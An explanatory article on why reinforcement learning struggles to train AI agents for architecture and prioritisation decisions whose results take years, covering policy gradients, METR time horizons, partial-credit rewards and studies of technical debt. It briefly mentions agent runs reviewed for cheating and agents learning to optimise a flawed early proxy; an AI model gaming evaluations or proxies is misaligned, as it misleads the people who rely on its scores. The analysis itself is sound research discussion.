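# Training AI agents for technical decisions that take years to judge

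## What makes a multi-year technical decision different from a long task

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor, a terminal or a web browser, to work through a task one action at a time. Developers train agents mainly on tasks whose result a program can check within minutes or hours, such as fixing a bug, speeding up a function or solving a mathematics problem with a known answer. Engineers and managers also decide how to build a system and what to work on first, and they find out whether they decided well months or years later, if at all. These decisions give a training process very little to learn from, and the length of the work is only a small part of the reason.

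An architecture decision is a choice about a system's main parts and how they depend on one another, and it is hard to reverse once other work relies on it. Choosing how to store a company's customer records is an architecture decision because several hundred pieces of code may rely on the original format after a year, whereas an engineer can rename a variable in a minute. Prioritisation means choosing which work to do first, and which not to do, with limited people, money or computing power. Prioritisation decisions leave even less to examine than architecture decisions, because nobody can test work that a team decided not to do.

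### How developers train agents

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts a model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of writing and code. A model learns a lot about software design this way, because the text includes textbooks, design documents and engineers' arguments. But this material is mostly opinions about designs, and probably only a small share of it describes how a design turned out over several years.

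In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it to make rewarded behaviour more likely. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) reports that by October 2025 developers were using reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of all major general-purpose models.

When a model is trained to fix a bug, the training program sets up a fresh copy of the code base, and the model works on it until it finishes or reaches its limit on actions. One complete attempt is called a rollout. A test suite then runs, and the rollout earns 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. This score is a verifiable reward because an automatic check computes it, and an outcome reward because it is a single score that arrives at the end.

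The program collects several rollouts from the same starting point and compares them. In one widely used scheme, group-relative policy optimisation, it subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. Suppose three of eight rollouts pass. The average is 3/8, or 0.375, so each passing rollout gets +0.625 and each failing one gets −0.375. The program then changes the parameters to make the tokens in passing rollouts more likely and those in failing rollouts less likely, in proportion to these values. (The full method also divides by the spread of the rewards and limits the size of each change.) If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

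Every token in a rollout gets the same number, whether it was part of the line that fixed the bug or part of a pointless search much earlier. This scheme does not directly solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later result. It relies on very many rollouts, because useful actions appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones.

All of this requires a check that is quick and takes few resources, and a starting state that the program can restore whenever it needs to. Programming and mathematics offer both. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found the recent speed-up in AI progress mostly in those two fields and cautioned that tasks with answers that are harder to check may not have shared in it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on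 Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply because success is too poorly defined or takes too long to confirm.

When no program can check the result, developers can use a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's work, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. One example in AI Engineer's *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work* (2026), a talk by the two founders of Theta Software, which sells training environments, is an agent that repairs a failed software deployment. The judge has to read the server logs from after the new deployment, because a record that the agent requested one doesn't show that it worked. Judge models let developers train agents on a wider range of tasks, but they still rely on evidence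 that exists shortly after the agent's last action.

### What "long-horizon" can mean

People in the field call a task "long-horizon" when it takes an agent many actions, when it would take a person many hours, or when its result appears late. These properties often occur together, but a task can have any one without the others.

Episode length is the number of actions an agent takes before a task ends, though developers also measure it in tokens or tool calls. The Theta founders warned that such counts depend on the model and the software around it, so 500,000 tokens for one company's model is a poor guide to how many another's would need. Long episodes are hard in their own way because the agent may run out of room for its history or lose information it needs later.

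The best-known measure in the field is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's reasoning, given in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), was that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

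The calculation, as set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, begins with people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For some tasks it falls back on experts' estimates. It then runs the agent six times on every task, scores the runs and has reviewers look at any that suggest cheating. Finally it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success, p, for a task of human length t. The curve takes the logarithm of task length as its input, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, so one way to write it is

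p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

with h and β chosen to match the agent's results as closely as possible. At t = h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which p = 0.8, which works out as h × (1/4)^(1/β); with β = 1 it would be a quarter of h.

The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, and the success rate on individual tasks varies widely. METR found that, among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Difficulty also rises unevenly with the logarithm of human time, although the curve assumes an even rise. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that difficulty for the AI systems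 hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Advancing from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents METR's latest results, dated 20 November 2026, puts the time horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about one human working week. This figure comes secondhand, through The Information and Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which gives no confidence interval. The margin of error is certainly wide. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's calculation to account for uncertainty in the human completion times. It found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons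 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor holds for the newest results, a forty-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

A horizon of a week refers to how long the work would take a person. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the agent may work for much less than a week. The Theta founders gave the example of an analyst who wants different colours throughout a large workbook. Changing them by hand could take days, but an agent can write a short script to do it, so the episode is brief.

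Feedback delay is the calendar time between a decision and the evidence of whether it was sound. Neither the time a person needs to do the work nor the number of actions an agent takes measures this delay. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the hardest tasks in METR's earlier suite took people about 30 hours. An automatic check could score those tasks once the work was done. By contrast, an engineer may settle an architecture decision with an afternoon's reading and a two-page memo, which an agent could produce in perhaps fifty actions, but the evidence arrives three years later. A model could reach a time horizon of a year without ever having had feedback on a decision like that.

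*Against the METR graph*, a critical essay by Witkin, quotes a list by METR's researchers of several ways their original tasks differ from real work. Automatic scoring leaves little room for open-ended solutions or value judgements. Very few of the tasks punish a single mistake, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. In an architecture decision, one mistake can waste a year, and customers, staff and competitors all move in the meantime. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, so the list fits the newest suite less well. But lengthening tasks gets expensive. Lee estimated that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and doubted that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs to do it.

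Feedback on a technical decision is slow partly because the work that tests it takes time, and partly because some results depend on events that happen on their own schedule. Fast agents might build three years' worth of features on a design within weeks, and so discover where it makes features hard to add, but they cannot make customers renew their contracts any sooner.

### A start-up with two decisions to make

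A hypothetical company with ten engineers sells booking software to medical clinics and has forty paying customers. This month it has to decide two things.

The architecture decision is between one shared database and separate services. With a shared database, the code for bookings, billing and reminders reads and writes the same tables. This is simple to build, and a single query can match a booking to its invoice, but a change to one table can break every part that uses it. With separate services, each part keeps its own data and the others request it over the network. Teams can change their own part freely, but they have more systems to run, calls between services sometimes fail, and copies of the same data may not match.

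The prioritisation decision is how the engineers should spend the next three months. They can build the features that paying customers have requested, or they can rebuild the scheduling code, which the founders wrote in a hurry. That code carries technical debt, which is the extra work that later changes require because an earlier change was made to meet an immediate need.

| Time since the decision | What the company knows about the database or services | What it knows about the features or rebuild |
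|---|---|---|
| One week | A prototype runs and its tests pass, as they would under either design | Customers have reacted to the plan; no work is complete |
| Three months | How quickly the team delivers; services still look expensive, because much of their cost comes at the start | Whether customers use the new features; or that the rebuild took three months' wages and gave customers nothing new |
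| One year | How often teams wait for one another over a table, or how often calls between services fail | Which customers renewed, and how long a typical change to the scheduling code takes |
| Three years | Whether the company grew enough to need services, and what any later switch cost | Whether the company survived, and how much of the code from that quarter is still in use |

The early evidence is sparse and biased. At three months the shared database and the feature requests will tend to look better, even if the other choices were right in the long run. Delivery speed at three months is a proxy, an early measurement used in place of the distant outcome that matters. An agent trained on this proxy would learn to prefer options that take less work now. After a year the evidence is more relevant, but by then the company may also have doubled its staff, raised its prices and lost a competitor,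 and it is hard to separate the decision's effect on renewals from the effects of these changes.

### Three obstacles to learning from such decisions

Feedback on a multi-year decision comes late. A training program can score thousands of attempted bug fixes in a day, while the start-up gets one result in three years, and by then the developer will have replaced the model that gave the advice several times. Delay also increases the number of examples a learner needs. Theoretical results can quantify this increase, and training experiments with longer tasks can show how long a task current methods can handle. Simulated companies, in which years pass in minutes, and replayed software histories, in which the later events are already recorded, are attempts to avoid the wait.

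The start-up never observes the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if it had chosen the other option. Reinforcement learning on bug fixes produces counterfactuals easily, because eight rollouts from the same starting point give eight outcomes to compare. The start-up has only one outcome. In the arithmetic above it is a group of one, so the average equals its own reward and the difference is zero however well or badly things went. Other companies' histories are only partly helpful, because firms that choose separate services may be larger or richer to begin with and might have done better under any design. The same problem weakens most records of human projects as evidence about cause. Paired experiments, in which people or agents continue from two differently built versions of the same software, come closer to the missing comparison, as do simulations that researchers can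 restart.

People also disagree about what counts as success. Suppose that after three years the start-up is alive and growing slowly, its largest customer is delighted, and every change to the product takes two weeks. From the same facts, the chief executive may call the original decisions sound and the lead engineer may call them a disaster. Lee says that people may not agree on whether finished work was done well, and that we struggle to judge human workers in the same situations. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the need for mechanical scoring tilts AI benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. To turn the start-up's result into a reward, somebody would first have to define success, perhaps as revenue in the third year or hours per change, and the agent would learn that definition with its faults. The relevant evidence is how closely experts agree when they assess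 the same decision, and how well judge models match either the experts or the recorded outcomes. Observing agents inside AI laboratories and software firms adds the views of the people who have to live with the results.

A fix for one obstacle can run into another. A simulated company, for example, removes the wait and allows any number of restarts, but whoever writes the simulation has to decide how customers respond to a late feature or an outage, and those choices determine much of what the agent will learn.

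## What theory says about learning from late and noisy results

Reinforcement learning theory can give rough estimates of how many outcomes a training process needs. The number rises steeply when successes are rare, and it also rises when results depend heavily on luck. Waiting years for a result is a separate problem, and most methods that make learning more efficient don't shorten the wait.

### How one reward reaches every action

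The common ways of training language models with reinforcement learning, including group-relative policy optimisation, all estimate a quantity that researchers call the policy gradient. In its simplest form it is

∇J(θ) = E[ (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and J(θ) for the average reward the model earns with them. The symbol ∇ means the direction of parameter change that raises the quantity after it fastest. The action at step t is aₜ, usually one token for a language model, and sₜ is the model's entire input at that step. The term π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gives to that action given that input. Σₜ is the sum over all the steps of a rollout, R is the reward at the end, and b is a baseline, usually the average reward on the same task. E is the average over many rollouts.

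The term (R − b) doesn't depend on t, so every action in a rollout gets the same weight. Suppose an agent takes fifty actions to advise the clinic-software start-up and chooses the shared database on the twelfth. If the company succeeds (R = 1) and the average outcome for such companies is b = 0.6, all fifty actions get a weight of 0.4, including a pointless search on the fortieth. The positive and negative weights on such searches cancel out only over many rollouts.

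Useful actions also receive contradictory weights. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) counted how often the same action in the same situation earned a positive weight in one rollout and a negative weight in another. After these opposing weights cancelled out, less than 20% of the learning signal was left. Between 39% and 47% of the rollouts were partial successes, which scored zero, just as complete failures did.

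*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes the noise in the gradient as the product of two factors. One is the spread of the final rewards around the baseline, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps because the same action may precede very different endings. The other is the size of ∇ log π, which becomes very large for rare actions because the gradient of a logarithm divides by the probability. An unusual but good design choice would therefore produce especially noisy updates. But the length of a task is not enough to predict the noise. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that the noise also depends on the baseline, on how the gradients of different actions are correlated and on which rollouts the model tends to produce. Any formula that relates noise to length holds only for a particular simplified task.

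### The arithmetic of rare success

If a task involves fifty dependent choices that must all be right, an agent that gets each one right 90% of the time succeeds with probability 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%, or one rollout in 194. In a group of eight rollouts, there is a 96% chance that all eight fail and the agent learns nothing from them. At 99% per choice, the success rate would be about 60%. With a hundred choices at 90%, it would be one in 38,000.

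This calculation assumes the choices are independent, which can make it too optimistic. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school maths problems so that each answer fed into the next problem. Their model solved 82.79% of single problems, so independent errors would have given 68.54% on chains of two and 56.75% on chains of three. It actually solved 35.06% and 20.07%. They attribute this to the additional skills that long chains require, such as keeping track of intermediate values. The calculation is also too pessimistic in one respect, because engineers and agents often notice and repair mistakes. Architecture decisions allow less repair than most work because they are hard to reverse.

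Motwani and colleagues also worked out what rare success does to the gradient. They define its signal-to-noise ratio as the squared length of the average gradient divided by the variance around it, and show that in their model of a task

signal-to-noise ratio ∝ N × s

where N is the number of rollouts in an update and s the probability of success. If s falls from 50% to 0.5%, an equally reliable update needs a hundred times as many rollouts. Since s shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain, N has to grow exponentially. The improvement available from even a perfectly measured gradient shrinks too.

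One proposed solution is a curriculum in which the model masters short chains before attempting longer ones. In theory, the number of rollouts needed per update then grows linearly with chain length instead of exponentially, and training runs that vary episode length test this idea. The theory relies on every short chain being the beginning of a longer one, so that what the model learned earlier still applies. What it learns from a three-month version of the start-up's database decision doesn't carry over in the same way, because at three months the cheaper design tends to look better whether or not it is the right one.

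### Progressive point matching

The other obvious way to deal with rare success is to give partial credit. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyses this approach for tasks made up of "reasoning points", intermediate results that later work can use without revisiting how the model reached them, like a lemma in a proof. Some points are prerequisites of others, and the goal depends on all of them. The theorem assumes that once the model has reached a point's prerequisites, it reaches that point with a fixed probability p, independently of what happens at other points.

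Fu and colleagues measure the signal-to-noise ratio of one rollout as the average gradient divided by its standard deviation. If the only reward is for reaching the goal and there are n points, this ratio shrinks as p^(n/2). Only a fraction pⁿ of rollouts earn a reward, so the average gradient shrinks roughly as pⁿ. The variance shrinks at about the same rate, so the standard deviation shrinks only as p^(n/2). The number of rollouts needed for a reliable update therefore grows as 1/pⁿ, which agrees with the result in *H1*, whose ratio is the square of this one. At p = 0.9, every 22 additional points multiply the number of rollouts needed by ten.

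Partial credit changes the rate of growth. The training program can score a whole rollout by the fraction of points it reached, or credit each segment with the points reached in it. The last column of the table applies the theorem to a task that doubles in length.

| Reward | How the signal-to-noise ratio changes with n | Rollouts needed when n goes from 50 to 100, with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Only for reaching the goal | p^(n/2) | About 194 times as many |
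| Fraction of points reached, same weight for every token | 1/√n | Twice as many |
| By segment, each point requires the one before | Constant | About the same |
| By segment, points independent of one another | √n | Half as many |

The second row holds only under some further conditions on how the points depend on one another, and segment-level credit doesn't always do as well as in the last two rows. Its ratio grows as the average number of points reached divided by the standard deviation of that number. The worst case is what the paper calls a dandelion graph, in which a very large number of points depend on one point that the model seldom reaches. The later points then succeed or fail together, and the ratio falls as 1/√n, which is still far better than exponential decline. An architecture decision is similar, because so much later work depends on it.

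Fu and colleagues simulated a long task with a reward only at the end and needed over 12 million samples to observe a single success. Success would be roughly that rare in a task that required about 155 correct choices in a row, each with a 90% chance of being right.

The remedy starts from one reference solution per task. A language model lists the solution's reasoning points and notes which depend on which. During training, a judge model counts how many points each rollout has reached by the end of each segment, and the segment's reward is the increase in that count. If a rollout reaches two points in its first segment, none in its second, one in its third and then gets stuck, its segments earn 2, 0, 1 and 0, whereas a single final reward would have given the whole attempt zero.

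A well-known flaw of naive partial credit is that a model that collects many intermediate points but never finishes can earn more than one that reaches the goal by another route. Progressive point matching counts a point as reached once the rollout has reached everything that depends on it, so a rollout that reaches the goal gets full credit however it got there. The segment rewards add up to the final count, so this reward and the final reward have the same best policies if some policy can reach the goal with certainty.

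The gains were large on long synthetic problems and small or absent elsewhere. On generated maths problems with 16 steps, a small model reached 8.4% when trained on a final reward and 41.5% with segment-level matching. With 24 steps it reached 9.1% and 19.1%, and with only 8 steps the final reward did slightly better (68.4% against 65.2%). Another test used maths problems that the untrained model had failed to solve in 16 attempts each. At a larger token budget, training on final rewards left the success rate at 0.4%, while progressive point matching raised it to 3.5%. Progressive point matching scored 45.9% on a broader collection of maths problems, against 44.1% for training on final rewards, but 53.5% against 56.0% on the AIME 2025 competition.

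Fu and colleagues used models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters in their experiments and leave longer tasks, such as agentic coding, to future work. They also found that partial credit alone was not always enough. On the 24-step problems, success fell from 19.1% to 6.3% when they left out the final reward.

The method seems hard to apply to the start-up. Nobody has a reference solution for its next three years, and the history of one successful competitor would mix good decisions with luck. The theory also assumes that a rollout never loses progress. This is reasonable for a proof, where a lemma stays proved, but in software a feature that works when it is added can stop other features from working months later.

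### What the wait costs

In the three years (about 26,280 hours) it takes to learn one outcome, an agent could complete about 1,640 consecutive tasks of 16 hours each. If 16 hours is how long a skilled person would take, this count is too low, because agents usually work much faster, as Kwa notes in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*.

The wait matters so much because training is sequential. The model makes some attempts, the program uses the results to update it, and the updated model makes new attempts. Fu and colleagues used 150 such updates in their standard set-up, and each experiment took 12 to 24 hours. If the results for each update took three years to arrive, 150 updates would take 450 years.

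A developer could avoid some of this by reusing old outcomes, but the model has changed since it produced them. The usual correction weights each old rollout by how much more or less likely the current model is to take the same actions. The weight is the product of the ratios for each action, so if the current model is 10% more likely to take each of fifty actions, the rollout gets a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A handful of old rollouts can then dominate the update. A three-year-old result also reflects the prices, tools and customers of that time, and correcting for the model's behaviour can't account for how those have changed.

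Many reinforcement learning methods also discount late rewards, multiplying them by a number γ slightly below 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99 per day, a reward that arrives after three years keeps 0.99¹⁰⁹⁵ of its value, or about 0.00002. A benefit in three years would have to be some 60,000 times as large as a benefit tomorrow to count as much, so training would favour decisions that look good within a month. Raising γ to 0.9982 would keep about 14% of the reward, but the agent's score would then also include three years of events unrelated to its decision. A developer could instead discount per action, and with γ = 0.99 a memo that took fifty actions would keep about 60% of its reward. This preserves the learning signal only because it ignores calendar time, and the developer would still have to wait three years for the result.

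### What luck costs

Good decisions often end badly and poor ones end well. Suppose projects succeed 55% of the time under one architecture and 50% of the time under another. To detect the difference with the usual statistical standards, the number of projects needed for each option is approximately

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome when the odds are near even. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The 0.05 is the difference to be detected, five percentage points. Detecting a difference of ten points would take only about 390 projects per option. Few engineers see even thirty comparable projects in a career, so one engineer's experience can't settle a question like this one.

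Running similar projects in parallel reduces the effect of luck. If a developer could start 3,140 of them on the same day, half under each architecture, averaging would remove most of the noise. But the results would still arrive three years later, and the developer would have one very reliable comparison rather than a series of lessons that build on one another.

Copies also help less when the same events affect many of their projects. Events that affect both options equally, such as a recession, largely cancel out in the comparison, but events that affect only one option do not. For example, all the projects on the shared database might suffer together if its supplier doubled the price. With a correlation of 0.01 between the outcomes of projects under the same option, 1,570 projects give about as much information as 94 independent ones. The correlation may well be higher for copies of a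 single model, because they tend to repeat one another's mistakes.

### Scoring decisions before the outcome arrives

A value function is a learned estimate of how well a given situation will eventually turn out. Here, V(s) is the estimated chance that the start-up, in situation s, will be healthy in three years. If V is 0.50 before the database decision and 0.58 six weeks later, when two clinics have tried the prototype, training can credit the actions in between with +0.08 without waiting for the three-year outcome. This also reduces noise, because luck in the second and third years no longer affects the score.

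Somebody has to fit V to finished cases first, and if no records exist, the first cases take three years to arrive. After that, the program could score new decisions immediately instead of waiting before every update, for as long as the same early signs continued to predict the same results. The description of the situation must also include whatever will matter later. If the description of the code leaves out which parts depend on which, two designs with very different long-term results will receive the same estimate. Economists use a related tool, the surrogate index, which combines several early measurements into a forecast of a late outcome.

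Value functions also work less well over long delays. *From Reasoning to Agentic* discusses Monte Carlo methods, which wait for the actual outcome, and temporal-difference methods, which adjust each estimate towards the next one. It argues that both become less effective when an early choice of strategy shows its consequences only many turns later. Monte Carlo estimates include the effects of all the chance events before the outcome. In temporal-difference methods, today's estimate depends on next month's, which depends on the one after that, so an error near the end can spread back to the earliest estimates.

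Reward redistribution divides the final reward among the earlier steps that earned it, so that the parts add up to the whole. If the start-up's success is worth 1, the database choice might get 0.4 and the pointless search 0. *From Outcomes to Actions* takes a related approach, using hindsight to decide which actions deserve credit. Redistributing the reward after the outcome is known reduces noise but doesn't shorten the delay. Milestone rewards arrive earlier, but using them requires already knowing which milestones lead to success.

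Rewarding the wrong milestones can be worse than rewarding none. Fu and colleagues also trained a model on the final reward plus a reward from a judge for each logically consistent segment. On the 8-step problems, this model reached 32.9%, less than half the score of the model trained on the final reward alone. A rule such as "reward every well-argued design document" carries the same risk, because a well-argued design may not last.

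### The effective horizon length argument

The idea that long feedback loops make training more expensive has an older history in forecasting. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, estimated when computing power would suffice to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. Part of the estimate was the "effective horizon length". This is roughly how much experience a model must process to tell whether a small change to it has made it better or worse. The calculation was

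training computation = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the computation the model uses per second of experience, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants that determine how many samples a model of that size needs. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, so H could be about a second. If an ability needed a year of experience per lesson, H would be about 31.5 million seconds, and the bill for training would rise by the same factor.

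Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested whether the cost really rises in proportion. Their agent saw a random handwritten digit at each step and had to name it. They lengthened the horizon artificially, by letting rewards from later, unrelated steps count towards each answer. In theory, the noise in the gradient should be

Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

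where h is the horizon in steps, Σ is the noise inherent in the task, and Π is the noise from crediting the wrong actions. At h = 1 the second part disappears. In their set-up h equals 2/(1 − γ) − 1, so a discount of 0.99 corresponds to 199 steps. Going from there to 1,095 steps, one for each day of three years, would multiply the second part by about 5.5. The number of steps the agent needed to reach 99% accuracy did follow a straight line with an intercept quite closely, though less well for short horizons and large models. So a longer horizon costs less than proportionally at first and approximately proportionally later.

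Linear growth is much slower than the exponential growth in the analysis of progressive point matching because the two theories describe different difficulties. The digit-reading agent received useful feedback at every step, so success was never rare and the agent never had to discover a long sequence of correct actions. Hilton and colleagues list this among the limits of their analysis, along with the assumption that the steps are independent. They suspect that the horizon that matters in practice depends on how long rewards take to follow the actions the agent is currently learning. For models of the same size, efficient training took about 2,000 times longer on the video game Dota 2 than on digits with a horizon of one step. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites the result from Hilton and colleagues in support of adapting the length of an agent's episodes to its ability.

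Another objection is that a model's horizon can differ between phases of training. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests using a horizon of 1 for pretraining and a longer one for reinforcement learning, and estimating the compute for each phase separately. The paper doesn't test this approach, but it fits how developers now train agents. A model can learn most of what it knows about software efficiently from text, and need slow feedback only for what the text doesn't contain.

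*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that the horizon assumptions in Cotra's forecast mattered little. Cotra considered horizons of seconds, weeks and years, and the extremes roughly cancelled in the average. The forecast of AI around the 2050s now looks too late mainly because it put progress in algorithms at about 30% a year, while later estimates put it near 200%. Alexander adds that differences between horizons hardly register in a calculation that spans twelve orders of magnitude. The cancelling seems a better explanation, since a year is more than seven orders of magnitude longer than a second.

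Alexander also doubts that advanced AI will need a horizon of years, because most human projects either take less time or divide into shorter pieces, and employees often leave before a long project ends. This is a good argument about how much work an agent must do in one go, but dividing the work doesn't shorten the feedback delay. If ten engineers each spend four months on the booking software and then leave, the company still doesn't learn until the third year whether the database was a mistake, and the engineer who chose it may never find out.

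## What records of human software projects can tell us about good decisions

Thousands of companies have already made architecture decisions and seen the results. If each decision came with a reliable verdict, an AI developer could fit a value function to these cases instead of waiting three years for the first result. Researchers have found strong links between the structure of software and its later costs. But they have mostly measured files, developers and opinions, and such findings are hard to turn into verdicts on decisions.

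### Tightly coupled code and its later costs

Two parts of a program are coupled when a change to one may require a change to the other. Sturtevant (2013), in *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, studied coupling in eight consecutive releases of one company's mature commercial product. He traced which files depended on which, including indirect links. If the billing code uses the booking code and the booking code uses the calendar, billing also depends on the calendar. He classified files with few links in either direction as peripheral and those with many links in both directions as core. Core files often had many links because they depended on one another in large loops.

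The bug data had 94,364 observations, each covering one file in one release. Sturtevant used regression to hold constant the file's size, its age, the amount of other work on it and the complexity of the code inside it. A typical file with simple internal logic needed 0.059 bug fixes per release if it was peripheral and 0.200 if it was in the core, which is 3.4 times as many, or about one extra fix per core file every seven releases.

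Sturtevant also compared the output of each of 178 developers across different releases. The same person produced fewer lines of code when more of their work was in the core, and he estimated that moving from the least to the most complex regions would halve a developer's output. Lines of code are a crude measure, because ten careful lines in the core may be worth more than a hundred elsewhere. Developers who worked only in the core had an estimated 31% chance of leaving the company, against 2% for those who worked only at the periphery. The margins of error are wide, at 15% to 51% for the first group and nearly zero to 14% for the second. MacCormack and Sturtevant later returned to how coupling affects defect-related work in *Technical debt and system architecture* (2016).

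*The Relationship between Evolutionary Coupling and Defects in Large Industrial Software* (2017) examined evolutionary coupling, the tendency of files to change together. Coupling was less likely to be related to defects in parts of the software with fewer files and fewer developers, and it correlated better with some types of defect than with others. A start-up with ten engineers may therefore learn less from coupling data than a large firm would.

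*Measure It?* (Ernst, Bellomo and colleagues, 2015) surveyed practitioners about where their technical debt came from. The survey went to more than 18,000 addresses at two multinational companies and a US government research laboratory; 1,831 people began it and 536 answered every question. Of the 544 people who ranked 14 possible sources of debt on their current project, 54% put bad architecture choices in the top three. Overly complex code had the next-highest average rank. Among people whose systems were at least six years old, 89% agreed that architectural issues were a significant source of debt, compared with 80% of those with systems under three years old.

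Only about 3% of the addresses produced a complete response to the survey, and people already worried about technical debt were probably more likely to take part. The researchers also acknowledge that their institute's reputation for work on architecture may have influenced the answers. Still, *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (2021) described the survey as the largest empirical study of technical debt so far. More recently, Bucaioni, Gorton and Pelliccione surveyed 31 professionals and interviewed six for *Technical Credit* (2026), which is about "technical credit", roughly the opposite of technical debt. They found that the idea appealed to practitioners but that there was little consensus on its definition.

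### Why finished projects make weak labels

To learn from past decisions, a model needs a label for each one, such as "sound" or "unsound". Sturtevant's dataset has many observations, but they all come from one product at one company. Nobody built a second version with looser coupling, so we can't tell from the data what that version would have cost. Core files may also need more fixes because they handle the hardest tasks or because more customers use them. His results suggest that tables shared by bookings, billing and reminders will have more bugs than code at the edges of the start-up's product, but the founders would still not know whether separate services would have been cheaper overall.

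Failed companies seldom leave usable records, so surveys of surviving companies can make a riskier design look better. Suppose 100 start-ups choose a shared database and 100 choose separate services. After three years, 60 of the first group are still in business, and 30 of those are happy with their design. Only 30 of the second group survive, because the services cost so much to build, but 24 of them are happy with their design. A survey of survivors would find 80% satisfaction with services and 50% with the shared database. But of the 100 companies that started with each design, only 24 survived and were happy with services, compared with 30 for the shared database. Sturtevant says he can't estimate the cost of complexity that gets out of control because he studied a successful firm.

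Projects that differ in design also differ in their teams and budgets. Sturtevant compared developers with themselves partly because a company might assign its most skilled people to the core, which would distort a comparison between developers. He couldn't do the same for staff turnover, because a person normally leaves a company only once. The start-up likewise chooses its first database only once, so a model trained on other companies' histories could attribute success to separate services when it came from a larger budget.

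A project's goals may change before anyone can judge the original decision. One respondent to the survey by Ernst and colleagues described a platform whose designers hadn't planned for it to scale. Moving it to a single-chip system later took about four person-years, but the original design may still have been right for the original product. If the booking company starts selling to hospitals in its second year, a database that suited forty clinics may become a serious problem. The label for the database decision would then depend on whether the founders should have foreseen the hospitals.

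People also judge decisions differently once they know the result. Ernst and colleagues sorted written answers into categories, and defined "architecture choice" as a mixture of intentional shortcuts and decisions that looked poor in hindsight. They concluded that other people had made most of the debt-producing decisions long before, and that those decisions may have looked correct at the time. An engineer who joins the start-up in its third year will see the slow database every day but may never hear about the month when the company nearly ran out of money. Bug trackers and version histories are less vulnerable to hindsight because people write the entries as they work, but the entries seldom list the options a team rejected.

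Records of prioritisation also contain few early rebuilds. About two thirds of the respondents in that survey didn't pay down debt at all or did so only when it blocked their progress. If the start-up looked to these records to decide whether to rebuild its scheduling code now, it would mostly find companies that had waited until they had no choice.

### When experience produces sound judgement

A developer could instead ask senior architects to grade decisions, but this helps only if their experience has taught them which decisions last. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), set out when to trust a professional's intuition. They were surprised by how much they agreed, since Kahneman was known for demonstrating errors in expert judgement and Klein for studying its successes. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the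 1990s that people develop expertise in decisions only under conditions that can be specified.

Kahneman and Klein argue that an expert's intuitive judgement can be trusted only under two conditions. The environment must contain early signs with a stable relationship to what happens later, and the expert must have had prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Firefighting commanders meet these conditions fairly well, because they can see signs that a building will collapse and soon learn whether they judged correctly. Experts who forecast political events over many years do not meet them, and did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

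Psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate, from wicked ones, where it misleads. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and confirmed his predictions. Similarly, if a research lead thinks a project is unpromising, gives it one junior researcher and ends it after a month, its failure will seem to confirm her judgment.

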